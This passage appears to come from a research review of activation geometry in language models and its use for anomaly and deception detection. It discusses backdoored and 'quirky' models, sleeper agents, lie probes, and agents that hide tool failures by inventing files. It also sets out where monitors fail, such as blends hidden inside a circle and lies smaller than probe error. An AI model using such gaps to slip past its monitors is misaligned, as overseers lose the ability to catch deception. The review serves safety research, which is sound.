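| Task | Distance along the activation curve or surface | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Words on a five-by-five grid, learned from the prompt | 0.99 | 0.90 |

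The correlation for ages is weaker evidence of proportional distances than the one for weekdays. If the steps between outputs were all equal, but the steps between activations alternated between one length and three times that length, the correlation over the 91 ages from 10 to 100 would still be above 0.999, because the uneven steps average out over long distances. For weekdays, with the seventh step a length in between, it would fall to about 0.91. A correlation of 0.99 for weekdays therefore suggests that the steps match.

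### Matching the answers is not matching the domain

None of these correlations involves the calendar. Suppose Llama often confused Saturday with Sunday but seldom confused Tuesday with Wednesday. The step from Saturday to Sunday could then be shorter than the step from Tuesday to Wednesday in both the activations and the behaviour. The two curves could match each other perfectly even though the calendar spaces the days equally. Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether activations match behaviour, but the five grades of claim concern a match with the domain, which needs a separate test.

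A small mountain-car network predicts the next video frame of a car driving in a valley, with a wall at one end of the track and a goal near the other. Its activation vectors for the wall and the goal are close together, apparently because both scenes look distinctive. The curve of activations therefore bends round until its ends nearly meet, and so does the curve of outputs. Distances along the two curves correlate at 0.99, but straight-line distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve at only 0.06. Someone who judged the car's position by straight-line distance between activations could mistake the start of the track for the end.

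The 0.99 is less independent than it seems, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "outputs" in this test from the activations rather than from the video. They based the probability for each position on the distance between the activation vector and the average vector for that position, so the two curves were likely to resemble each other. The predicted frames are better evidence. The car climbed the hill smoothly when the researchers moved the activations along the curve in activation space, but it blurred and then jumped to its destination when they moved them in a straight line.

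### What steering along the curve shows

Llama's answers also went through the days in order when its vector followed the weekday loop. This is partly due to the method, because the curve runs through each day's average vector, and a vector near Tuesday's average should produce the answer Tuesday. A curve drawn through the days in a scrambled order would probably produce answers in that order.

The results between the averages are more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities differed from those Llama produces without interference. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along a straight line, and the other three tasks had similar ratios. Near the middle of some straight paths, words unrelated to the task together received more probability than any single correct option. A straight line across the loop evidently takes the vector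 to places where later layers don't respond normally.

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a smooth path through the outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to lie on the curve. The resulting paths still bent towards the curve. For weekdays, they matched it with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. This is good evidence that the bend affects the output, though the match is far from exact.

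Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* attributes both weekday loops to the statistics of the training text. Those statistics can't fully explain the word grid, which exists only in the prompt. Moving along one dimension of the surface fitted to the grid's representations changed the predicted word's position along one axis of the grid and barely changed it along the other. The model was therefore using the grid it had just learned, at least to choose the next word.

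### Grids that stop working after the list ends

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* tests whether models can use such grids for anything else. It calls a representation "inert" for a task if a probe can decode it but it has no causal effect on the response. The researchers gave three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B random walks over words arranged in grids and lines. The models reliably continued a walk with a valid word when it formed the start of their own reply. They often failed when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply, although the geometry was just as clear.

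In a second task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. They were right at most about 40 percent of the time on four-by-four grids. For a one-square rule, that is little better than the 33 percent they would score by picking any neighbour seen in the walk, but for the two-square rule it suggests some use of the grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 percent, so difficulty with the rule explains only part of the failure.

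"Inert" may not quite describe the geometry in this second task, because the words' activation vectors reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples of the rule than during the walk. The models may have failed because the geometry was too weak in those examples, not because they didn't use it. The study didn't edit the activations, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

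Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better on lines. But the 2025 models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still performed very poorly on grids, even after 1,500 steps of the walk. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the layout, so its difficulty was in working out the layout and keeping it in a usable form.

### The same question at different places

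Most of the apparent conflict over calendar circles disappears once the results are sorted by token and layer.

| Token | Layer | What researchers found | Model and study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting day or month | Early layers, up to about 15–17 | Editing the calendar circle changes the answer | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B; Engels and colleagues |
| Last token | 18 | The total in base 10, with no reliable sign of the calendar circle | Llama 3.1 8B; Feucht and colleagues |
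| Last token | 22–25 | A circle of answers, which probes can read | Llama 3.1 8B; Feucht and colleagues |
| Last token | 28 | Moving along the loop changes the answer in order | Llama 3.1 8B; Wurgaft and colleagues |

Llama seems to read the starting month from a calendar circle, convert it to a number, add, and convert the total back to a month. The view that geometry copies text explains the calendar circle well, since months appear among similar words whether or not the model has to count them. The view that computation sets the geometry explains the number circles, whose periods suit addition in base 10. Nobody has yet explained how Llama turns 14 into February, or whether the circle of answers helps.

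Mistral might still rotate the calendar circle, as Engels and colleagues suggested. The swap between tasks would settle this, because a researcher could insert Mistral's state for "seven months after August" into an ordinary addition problem. An output of 15 would mean that Mistral adds as Llama does, while an output of 3 would mean that it had already wrapped the total around the year.

A different test would decide whether Llama uses the late circle to produce its answer. From layer 22 onwards, a researcher could change only the two coordinates of the answer's circle at the last token. If the answer stayed at February, the circle would be a by-product. If the model uses the circle's distances, a position halfway between February and March should split the probability about equally between those months, and so should a position halfway between December and January. If the answer changed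 only when the edit landed on another month's exact position, Llama would be using the circle as a set of twelve labels.

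## Whether an expected shape can reveal anomalous internal states

If a model normally places the weekdays on a circle, an activation vector that lands far from the circle may mean that the model is doing something unusual. An auditor who checked for this would not need examples of the fault in advance. The check has four steps:

1. Collect activation vectors from inputs on which the auditor trusts the model, all at the same layer and token.
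2. Fit the expected shape. For weekdays, this means finding the plane and the circle that best match the vectors for the seven days.
3. Measure how far a new activation vector lies from the nearest point on the circle.
4. Flag the vector if that distance is above a threshold, which the auditor sets so that only 1 percent of trusted vectors, say, exceed it.

### A state halfway between two days

Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and a fault leaves the model with the average of its vectors for Monday and Thursday. The average of two points on a circle lies inside it, and its distance from the circle is

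1 − cos(π × gap/7),

where the gap is in days. Monday and Thursday are three days apart, so their blend lies 0.78 off the circle. A blend of Monday and Tuesday lies only 0.10 off. If trusted vectors scatter around the circle with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold that flags 1 percent of them is about 0.26. It would catch the blend of Monday and Thursday but not the blend of Monday and Tuesday.

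If the right answer is Tuesday but the model produces an ordinary Thursday vector, that vector lies exactly on the circle, so no threshold can catch the error. The check can only find states that don't match any day. A blend of days isn't always a fault, either. When a model has read that a meeting is on Monday or Thursday, a state between the two might be appropriate.

The auditor also has to measure distances within the plane of the circle. Llama 3 8B's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions and also depend on the rest of the input sentence, so a vector's total distance from the circle could mostly reflect the wording. But a check confined to the plane can't detect anything outside it.

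### Mahalanobis distance

The usual detector makes no use of the domain's shape. It summarises the trusted vectors by their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely they vary in each direction. The score of a new vector x is its Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The detector measures a vector's distance from the average of the trusted vectors, in units of their spread in each direction. If the trusted vectors have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, uncorrelated direction, a shift of 1 scores 0.5 along the first and 10 along the second. The detector is therefore very sensitive to movement in directions where the trusted vectors vary little, whatever the cause.

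Mahalanobis distance is bad at detecting anomalies when the expected shape is hollow. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a unit circle, their mean is the centre and their variance is ½ in each direction, so the Mahalanobis distance is √2 times the distance from the centre. A state at the centre therefore scores 0, the least anomalous score possible, even though it is far from all seven days.

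| State | Distance from the circle | Distance from the nearest real day | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any real day, right or wrong | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Blend of Monday and Tuesday | 0.10 | 0.43 | 1.27 |
| Blend of Monday and Wednesday | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Blend of Monday and Thursday | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

By Mahalanobis distance, the blend of Monday and Thursday looks more normal than any real day.

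However, a different generic detector, one that measures the distance to the nearest trusted vector, would flag the same blend in the hole without any knowledge of the calendar. The shape helps more when the trusted data have gaps. If they include no Wednesdays, a real Wednesday is 0.87 from the nearest trusted day, farther than the blend of Monday and Thursday, so the nearest-vector detector would rank Wednesday as more suspicious than the blend. A circle fitted to the other six days still passes through Wednesday, so the shape check scores Wednesday at 0 and the blend at 0.78.

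### Models that follow a faulty rule for some people

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, aims to flag outputs that come from unusual internal processing, even if the outputs look fine. Testing it requires models with a known anomaly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by finetuning on questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. Under the Bob rule, for example, a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high, and a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

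Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer and fitted a Mahalanobis detector to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions. They tested whether Bob's hard questions scored higher than Alice's hard questions. With the best probes, the average AUROC was 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. But every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so the detector might have been responding only to the missing name.

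*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made this shortcut harder to use by putting 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used the twelve other Alice-like names, twelve Bob-like names and the hardest quarter. With Mistral 7B and Mahalanobis distance, detection did not improve on any task except modular addition, and on many tasks it became much worse.

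Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These are the average AUROCs:

| Task | Mistral | Llama | Model that did not learn the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | Mistral |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | |
| Does a city have over 30,000 people? | 0.91 | 0.49 | |
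| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.80 | 0.52 | Llama |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.74 | 0.53 | Llama |
| Is a review positive or negative? | 0.49 | 0.53 | |
| Is the answer to a science question right? | 0.52 | 0.42 | Llama |

On every arithmetic task, the best detector for each model scored at least 0.97. Outside arithmetic, Llama's scores were near chance, but on three of those five tasks Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was nothing to detect. The detectors did fail on the other two tasks, city populations and reviews. In the population task, however, the right answer was always yes for Alice's easy questions and always no for her hard ones, a flaw that could make normal test cases look anomalous.

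Mistral's score on modular addition is suspicious because Mistral had barely learned the faulty rule, so the detectors were probably responding to something else, perhaps the names. Detectors also scored about as well on questions where both rules gave the same answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection should produce this result, but so would a detector that responded to the names.

The choice of generic detector made little difference. The local outlier factor compares how crowded a vector's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, so it can detect a vector in a hole that Mahalanobis distance misses. Across tasks and layers, its scores correlated at 0.97 with those of Mahalanobis distance, which suggests that few of the anomalies lay in holes like the middle of the weekday circle. No detector did well when the squared distance between the average normal and anomalous vectors was less than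 1 percent of the total variance.

### Later models of normal activations

Several later detectors also model the region that normal activations occupy, but none uses a shape derived from a domain. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, describe a "benign manifold", but it is a flat subspace that they find by running PCA on activations from harmless conversations. They use it to rank whole models by safety. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) measures the angle between a prompt's activation vector and the main direction of safe prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) replaces the region with a second model, finetuned to copy the suspect model's activations on harmless text. A large mismatch on a new prompt counts as an anomaly.

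*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed description of the normal region. It sorts safe activations into clusters and scores each new activation by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, using only the most commonly active features. On harmful requests, hateful language and attacks, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.90 across five models with at least 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.89 for Mahalanobis distance. Choosing the most commonly active features separately for each cluster lowered the average to 0.79, so a more local description of normal activations is not always better.

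In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) detect anomalies from a model's loss rather than its activations, because attackers can craft inputs whose activations look normal. They make many slight changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. If the loss on a new input doesn't rise and fall with the loss on trusted inputs, the model probably uses a different mechanism to process it. In language models with backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour), the method achieved AUROCs of at least 0.98, including on models trained to disguise their activations, which suggests that mechanistic anomaly detection may not need activation geometry.

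### Errors in the gaps between digits

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a domain's own shape. They gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded its final-layer activations as it wrote the answers. The vectors formed ten clusters, one for each possible next digit. Within each cluster, they separated according to the carry from the columns to the right. Most errors were off by one, and their vectors tended to lie in the gaps between neighbouring clusters, much as a blend of two days lies off the weekday circle.

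Wen and colleagues explain the errors with a quantity they call the carry potential. If the next column to the right adds up to 14 and the one after it to 11, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. They suggest that the model estimates this number with some noise and rounds it down. A potential of 1.97 could then produce a carry of 2 instead of 1, while 1.51 is too far from 2 for a small amount of noise to change the carry. Errors did cluster where the potential was near a whole number, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 accounted for 80 percent of the variation in error rates.

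Their check uses two probes, one for the last digit of the column's own sum and one for the carry potential, and flags any written digit that is inconsistent with their combined outputs. Because it relies on these outputs rather than on distance from the clusters, it can also catch some coherent errors. For example, it flags a vector in the middle of the cluster for 7 if the column and the carry add up to 6.

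The check allows the potential to be off by 0.1 and replaces a flagged digit with the one the probes imply. This corrected 30 percent of wrong digits and left 98 percent of right ones alone, raising accuracy from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. But a probe trained simply to read the right digit raised accuracy to 89.1 percent, so the geometry added little. Wen and colleagues' main comparisons did not include an outlier detector such as Mahalanobis distance.

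Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had already compared probes that assume a circle with probes that don't. In Gemma 2 2B, digits formed a circle in late layers. In one pair of circular probes, one read the digit the model was about to write, the other read the correct digit, and a disagreement counted as an error. Most of their detectors, circular or not, were over 90 percent accurate on a set in which half the answers were wrong. On word problems, the circular probe read the model's answer with about 85 percent accuracy, compared with 92 percent for two other kinds of probe. All these probes were trained on labelled answers, and an auditor with such labels may gain little from also knowing the shape.

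### Shapes in pieces

Sparse autoencoders can be used to look for the expected shapes, as Engels and colleagues did when they found the weekday circles. But an autoencoder needs several features to represent a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two clean ways to do this. A small, fixed group of features can span the plane of the circle, or each feature can cover one stretch of it.

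They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two. Together, the features preserved the shapes, but each shape was spread over many partly redundant features, far more than the number of dimensions it occupied. For weekdays, individual features responded to particular days. For years, some features responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others responded to the decade.

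Anomaly detectors can miss a state whose features are normal individually but abnormal in combination. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for each weekday. It can reconstruct a blend of Monday and Thursday with zero error by activating both features at half strength. One detector that Johnston and colleagues tried counts the features that never appeared in the trusted data, and it would also give the blend a score of zero. To detect the blend, a detector has to account for how rarely Monday and Thursday occur together.

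Bhalla and colleagues used a statistical model of which features are active together, or exclude each other, to work out which features are pieces of the same shape. Without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific writing. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did, worked much less well. But many features respond to more than one concept, which muddles the groups, so Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround.

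### False alarms

An input can be unusual without being harmful. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added Mahalanobis distance to a classifier they had trained to recognise unsafe conversations. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of familiar safe conversations, this raised the share of unfamiliar failures caught from 39 to 45 percent. But the combined monitor also flagged 98.4 percent of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the trusted data cut the false alarms to 7.6 percent without reducing the share of failures caught. This fix took few examples, but someone first has to notice the problem and confirm that the conversations are harmless.

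Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty when they added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to the test. The AUROC of their simpler detector ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, so the detector usually scored harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text. Adjusting the scores within each cluster raised the AUROC above 0.96 on every model, but the adjustment used 1 percent of the unsafe data, so the detector no longer relied on safe examples alone.

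A shape check might work better on Swahili if the model places *Jumatatu* (Monday) on the same circle as "Monday", but it would fail if the Swahili days formed an identical circle in a different plane. Hu and colleagues similarly found that numbers keep nearly the same arrangement from task to task but in different directions. An expected shape can also be incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their helix missed structure that GPT-J uses for some calculations, and a check that treated everything outside the helix as suspicious could flag that normal activity as anomalous.

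The shape can also change from layer to layer. Sun and colleagues saw the circle of digits clearly at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B but not at layer 15. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues found that the last token at layer 18 holds a running total in base 10, before a circle of months appears in later layers. An auditor who expected the calendar circle at layer 18 would mistake ordinary arithmetic for an anomaly. The layers where a fault can be detected also vary between models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that signs of a backdoor appear in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in late layers of Gemma 2, so its detector scores every layer. A shape check that covered every layer would need a separate expected shape for each one.

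### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a known domain shape with a generic outlier detector on the same anomalies. Llama's representations of weekdays and months would be a good place to start, because moving activations along their loops at layer 28 changes the model's answers in calendar order. Researchers could use the same trusted activations to compare distance from the loop with Mahalanobis distance, distance from the nearest trusted vector, and distance from a curve drawn through the days in a scrambled order. If the scrambled curve detected anomalies as well as the loop did, knowing the calendar order would not improve detection.

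The trusted set should omit one weekday and a few months, because the shape should help most in filling such gaps. The test set should contain blends of two days, clean vectors for the wrong day, and harmless questions in unfamiliar wording or another language. It should also include mistakes that Llama makes on its own, because the blends researchers create may be rare in practice. Many of Qwen's addition errors did fall between clusters. But if most of Llama's wrong answers about months are clean vectors for the wrong month, their distance from the loop will not reveal them, however accurately researchers have fitted the loop.

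## Whether geometry can reveal deception

A model that deliberately states the wrong date may have ordinary activations, and a detector that looks for activations far from an expected shape would then miss the lie. Two other methods target deception more directly. One reads a value, such as a date, place or quantity, from the activations and compares it with the model's output. The other looks for a direction or shape that marks deception, whatever the lie is about.

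### Comparing internal and stated values

Suppose an AI agent reads in a log that a shipment left on Thursday, then tells its user that the shipment left on Monday. An auditor applies a weekday probe to the agent's activations, gets a result close to Thursday, and finds a gap of three days between that result and the agent's answer.

Known geometry helps here because the auditor can fit the probe on ordinary text about weekdays, without any examples of lies. The metric also measures how large each mismatch is, so the auditor can ignore small gaps that are probably probe error. The shape also suggests which probe to fit. When Sun and colleagues tried to read the first digit that Gemma 2 2B was about to write, a probe that assumed the digits lie along a line did badly at every layer. A probe that assumed a circle was about 92 percent accurate in the last few layers, though a probe with a separate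 direction for each digit was just as accurate.

Deciding which internal value to read is harder, because just before a model answers, its activations contain the answer it is about to give. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports that probes can recover the number a model will predict before it writes anything. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that a linear probe could predict whether Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B would answer "True" or "False", even under instructions to deceive. A probe like this would return Monday for the shipment, the same day the model gives, so the auditor would see no mismatch.

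Fitting the probe on honest text does not solve the problem. When a model answers honestly and correctly, the value it has read and the value it is about to state are the same, so the probe could learn to track either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that choose between two answers and lie to rivals but not to allies. In some of them, a truth probe at the final layer had an AUROC of 0.000 on answers to rivals, so it ranked false answers above true ones. The truth was still readable in the middle layers. An auditor would therefore do better to read the weekday there, or at the point where the agent reads the log.

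Sun and colleagues tested probes on a mix of sums that the model had got right and wrong, and the probes recovered the correct digit with over 90 percent accuracy. To test whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, they checked an early layer where other probes could already recover the digits of both numbers. The correct sum became recoverable only in much later layers, which suggests that the model had done at least part of the addition. Sun and colleagues think the probes worked out the answer from partial, noisy information rather than finding a finished one.

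Direct tests of this method are rare. Sun and colleagues studied honest mistakes, and the experiment with allies and rivals involved only a choice between two answers. No published experiment seems to compare a decoded date, place or quantity with a deliberate lie about it.

### How large a lie has to be

Probe error limits which lies the comparison can catch. Suppose the probe's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the auditor flags every gap larger than 3σ. About 0.3 percent of honest statements will then cause a false alarm. The chance of catching a lie depends on its size:

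| Size of the misstatement | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 2% |
| 2σ | 16% |
| 3σ | 50% |
| 4σ | 84% |
| 5σ | 98% |

If the probe dates events with a σ of ten years, it will miss half of all 30-year lies. Lies about places are also hard to detect. In Barenholtz's comparison, half of the locations predicted from Llama-2's activations fell within 758 kilometres of the right place. If those errors were normally distributed and equally spread in all directions, the threshold for the same false-alarm rate would be about 2,200 kilometres. An agent could say Paris instead of Lyon, about 390 kilometres away, without being flagged. Real errors usually include more extreme cases than a normal distribution, which would raise the threshold further.

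False alarms are more likely in long documents. If an honest report contains 50 dates and the probe's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 13 percent. Reading the same fact at several tokens can help, since averaging four independent readings halves σ. But if the probe consistently places one event 20 years too late, averaging won't correct it.

False claims about discrete values can be easier to detect. Beckmann and colleagues could identify nearly every Manhattan intersection from the activations of a model trained on random walks, so a false claim about its position might be detectable even if it was only one block off.

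### Mismatches without deception

A model's wrong answer can be an honest mistake even when the model represents the right one. In one test from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer found the right answer in 74 percent of the cases where the model had given a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports a similar gap in agents: their activations could indicate the better action even when the agents chose a worse one.

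Asking a model to check its answer may not separate mistakes from lies, because a model that isn't lying may still repeat its mistake. When Sun and colleagues told Gemma to redo steps that their detector had flagged in word problems, it corrected at most 21 of 178 real errors.

The value a probe recovers may also represent someone else's belief. If a character in a story expects a meeting on Monday after it has been moved to Thursday, a model needs both days to predict what she will do and what will happen when she arrives, so a weekday probe could return either. The same is true when a model lies about the day, because a model that plans around the user's false belief has to represent both the false day and the true one.

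Role-play causes a different problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a prompt from MASK, an honesty test, that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing its own rigid posture. The denial contradicts the facts in the prompt, but the model may have been playing a character, as an actor does, without trying to deceive anyone.

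Evidence from actions would help with all these cases. If the agent tells its user the shipment left on Monday but schedules the unloading for a Thursday departure, a simple mix-up is less likely. Smith and colleagues regard actions that contradict a model's assertions as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent.

### The geometry of truth

If models represented all true statements in one direction and all false ones in the opposite direction, an auditor could check a model's claims without a separate probe for each subject. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a direction in Llama-2 using simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements separated clearly in the first two principal components.

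Their simplest probe uses the difference between two averages,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation vector for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. Probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers were over 95 percent accurate on Spanish translations in both models, so they had found something more general than facts about numbers.

Truth probes might detect whether a statement is likely to appear in text rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negations. Llama-2's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Probes fitted to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood conflicted, so the truth probes had detected more than likelihood.

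Marks and Tegmark also added θ to the activations for false Spanish translations. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. A direction found by logistic regression, the standard way to fit a probe, scored only 0.33 despite similar accuracy as a classifier. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their directions affect the output. However, a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, which makes the results harder to interpret.

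Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain why a truth direction might form. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so keeping track of truth helps a model predict what comes next. Their one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. This explanation combines the copying and objective views, since the pattern is in the text and the network represents it because doing so lowers the loss.

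### One truth direction or many

Even Marks and Tegmark found that, at one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the one separating true from false negations of those statements. They suggest that the model also represents how closely two words, such as "Beijing" and "China", are associated. This association correlates with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones. The two directions aligned in later layers, and some other mismatches between directions disappeared in the larger model.

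Later studies found more lasting differences between tasks. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correct answers in science reasoning, biology and a test of common misconceptions. Across five models, no pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were between −0.17 and 0.17. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines with a magnitude of about 0.016, so the tasks may share something, but not a single truth direction.

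*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that directions fitted to simple facts worked on other recall questions but failed on most counting questions and on multi-step arithmetic. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), even probes trained on a mixture of tasks lost much of their accuracy. Combining the directions from other tasks also worked less well than fitting a probe to the task itself.

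Even a perfect truth direction would not detect every deception, because a model can mislead with true statements. For example, it could report the one test that passed and leave out the nine that failed. Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded deception from their study, along with obedience to instructions such as "Answer this question incorrectly".

### Probes for lies

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested probes trained directly on honest and deceptive answers, using four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies in the training data came from models whose system prompt told them to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got the statement right. The researchers hid the system prompt from the probes and tested them on statements not in the training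 data.

With all the data and full access to activations, the average AUROC was 0.99. But probes given only the text of the question and reply scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma, so reporting only the final score would greatly exaggerate what the activations contributed.

The probes did much worse on other kinds of lie, with an average AUROC of 0.67. In one test, models gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions to avoid helping someone with harmful intentions. The probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Probes given only a summary of the reply's word probabilities did better on these lies than probes also given activations. More training data tended to make activation probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to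 detect the effects of an instruction to lie.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) supports that explanation with cases where a model was supposed to lie but told the truth. Along the direction that separated honest answers from lies, these failed lies looked like successful ones, so a detector based on that direction would label true answers as lies. A different direction grouped the failed lies with honest answers. A classifier that followed three directions across the layers could distinguish honest answers, lies and failed lies 90 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

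Another useful control is a "naive liar", a model that gives the same false answers without any conflict with what it has learned. *Rift* (2026) makes this comparison in two small GPT-2 models using residual rank, a geometric measure of their hidden states. Residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high for deceptive answers as for the naive liar's matching answers, which is evidence that it doesn't respond only to falsehood. But without a matched honest answer, the measure failed to distinguish deception from uncertainty in the smallest model. *Rift* also reports that a probe transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but acknowledges that the probe may have responded to the wording of the prompts.

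### The curvature of a path

A probe usually examines a model's vector at one layer, but the vector also traces a path across layers. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, asks whether the path's length and bends can reveal deceptive reasoning. The subtitle mentions *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave badly in response to a hidden trigger, but the study used none. Anthropic researchers had trained such models, and linear probes detected them with over 99 percent accuracy, but the researchers warned that inserting the trigger might have made the signal unusually clear.

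Instead, Manson gave Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B conversations in which the user asks whether to disclose an earlier recommendation. The assistant's earlier thoughts, which Manson wrote, ranged from honest to malicious. For each reply, Manson calculated a "surface area",

A′ = Σ (Sᵢ + γκᵢ),

where Sᵢ is the length of a step, κᵢ measures how sharply the path bends there, and γ sets the weight of the bending. The measure treats a step as long if it greatly changes the scores of possible next tokens. Three other language models then classified the replies by how open they were.

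With the deceptive prompts, Llama's average surface area was 1,276 for the least open replies, 2,971 for moderately open ones and 2,396 for the most open, but the last two groups contained only 5 and 2 replies, compared with 40 in the first. With the honest prompts, Gemma showed no significant difference (p = 0.555) until Manson kept only the replies on which all three classifiers agreed. The p-value then fell to 0.048, but 60 of the remaining 63 replies were in the same category, so the comparison depended on the other three. With so many comparisons, one result just below 0.05 is unsurprising.

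Manson argues that curvature could detect deception that linear probes miss, but the study did not run any linear probes. It also took its labels from the text of the replies, so it supports the claim that explaining and evading produce different paths more strongly than the claim that lies have a characteristic curvature.

### Before an agent misreports a failure

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied unprompted deception. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not properly complete because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent could admit the failure or hide it, for example by inventing the file. The researchers marked the first step that revealed its choice and used only activations from before that step.

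They averaged these activations over tokens and steps, then trained a detector to measure whether a new case was more like the honest cases or the deceptive ones. The training set had 1,500 cases and the test set 500, both evenly divided between honest and deceptive. The AUROC was 0.894 with all the earlier steps and 0.904 without the last seven of them. Only longer episodes have any steps left after the last seven are removed, so the slight rise isn't evidence that the signal is stronger early on. When the researchers used only the first steps of each episode, the average AUROC was 0.512 with one step and 0.800 with ten.

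These results show that the outcome is often predictable in advance, but not that the agent has already formed a plan to deceive. Li and colleagues say that they labelled behaviour, not intent. The activations might reflect how badly the task is going, or a habit of guessing after repeated failures. Li and colleagues' training method discouraged the detector from relying on the type of task, but they report no comparison with a monitor that uses only the transcript, which might detect the same repeated failures.

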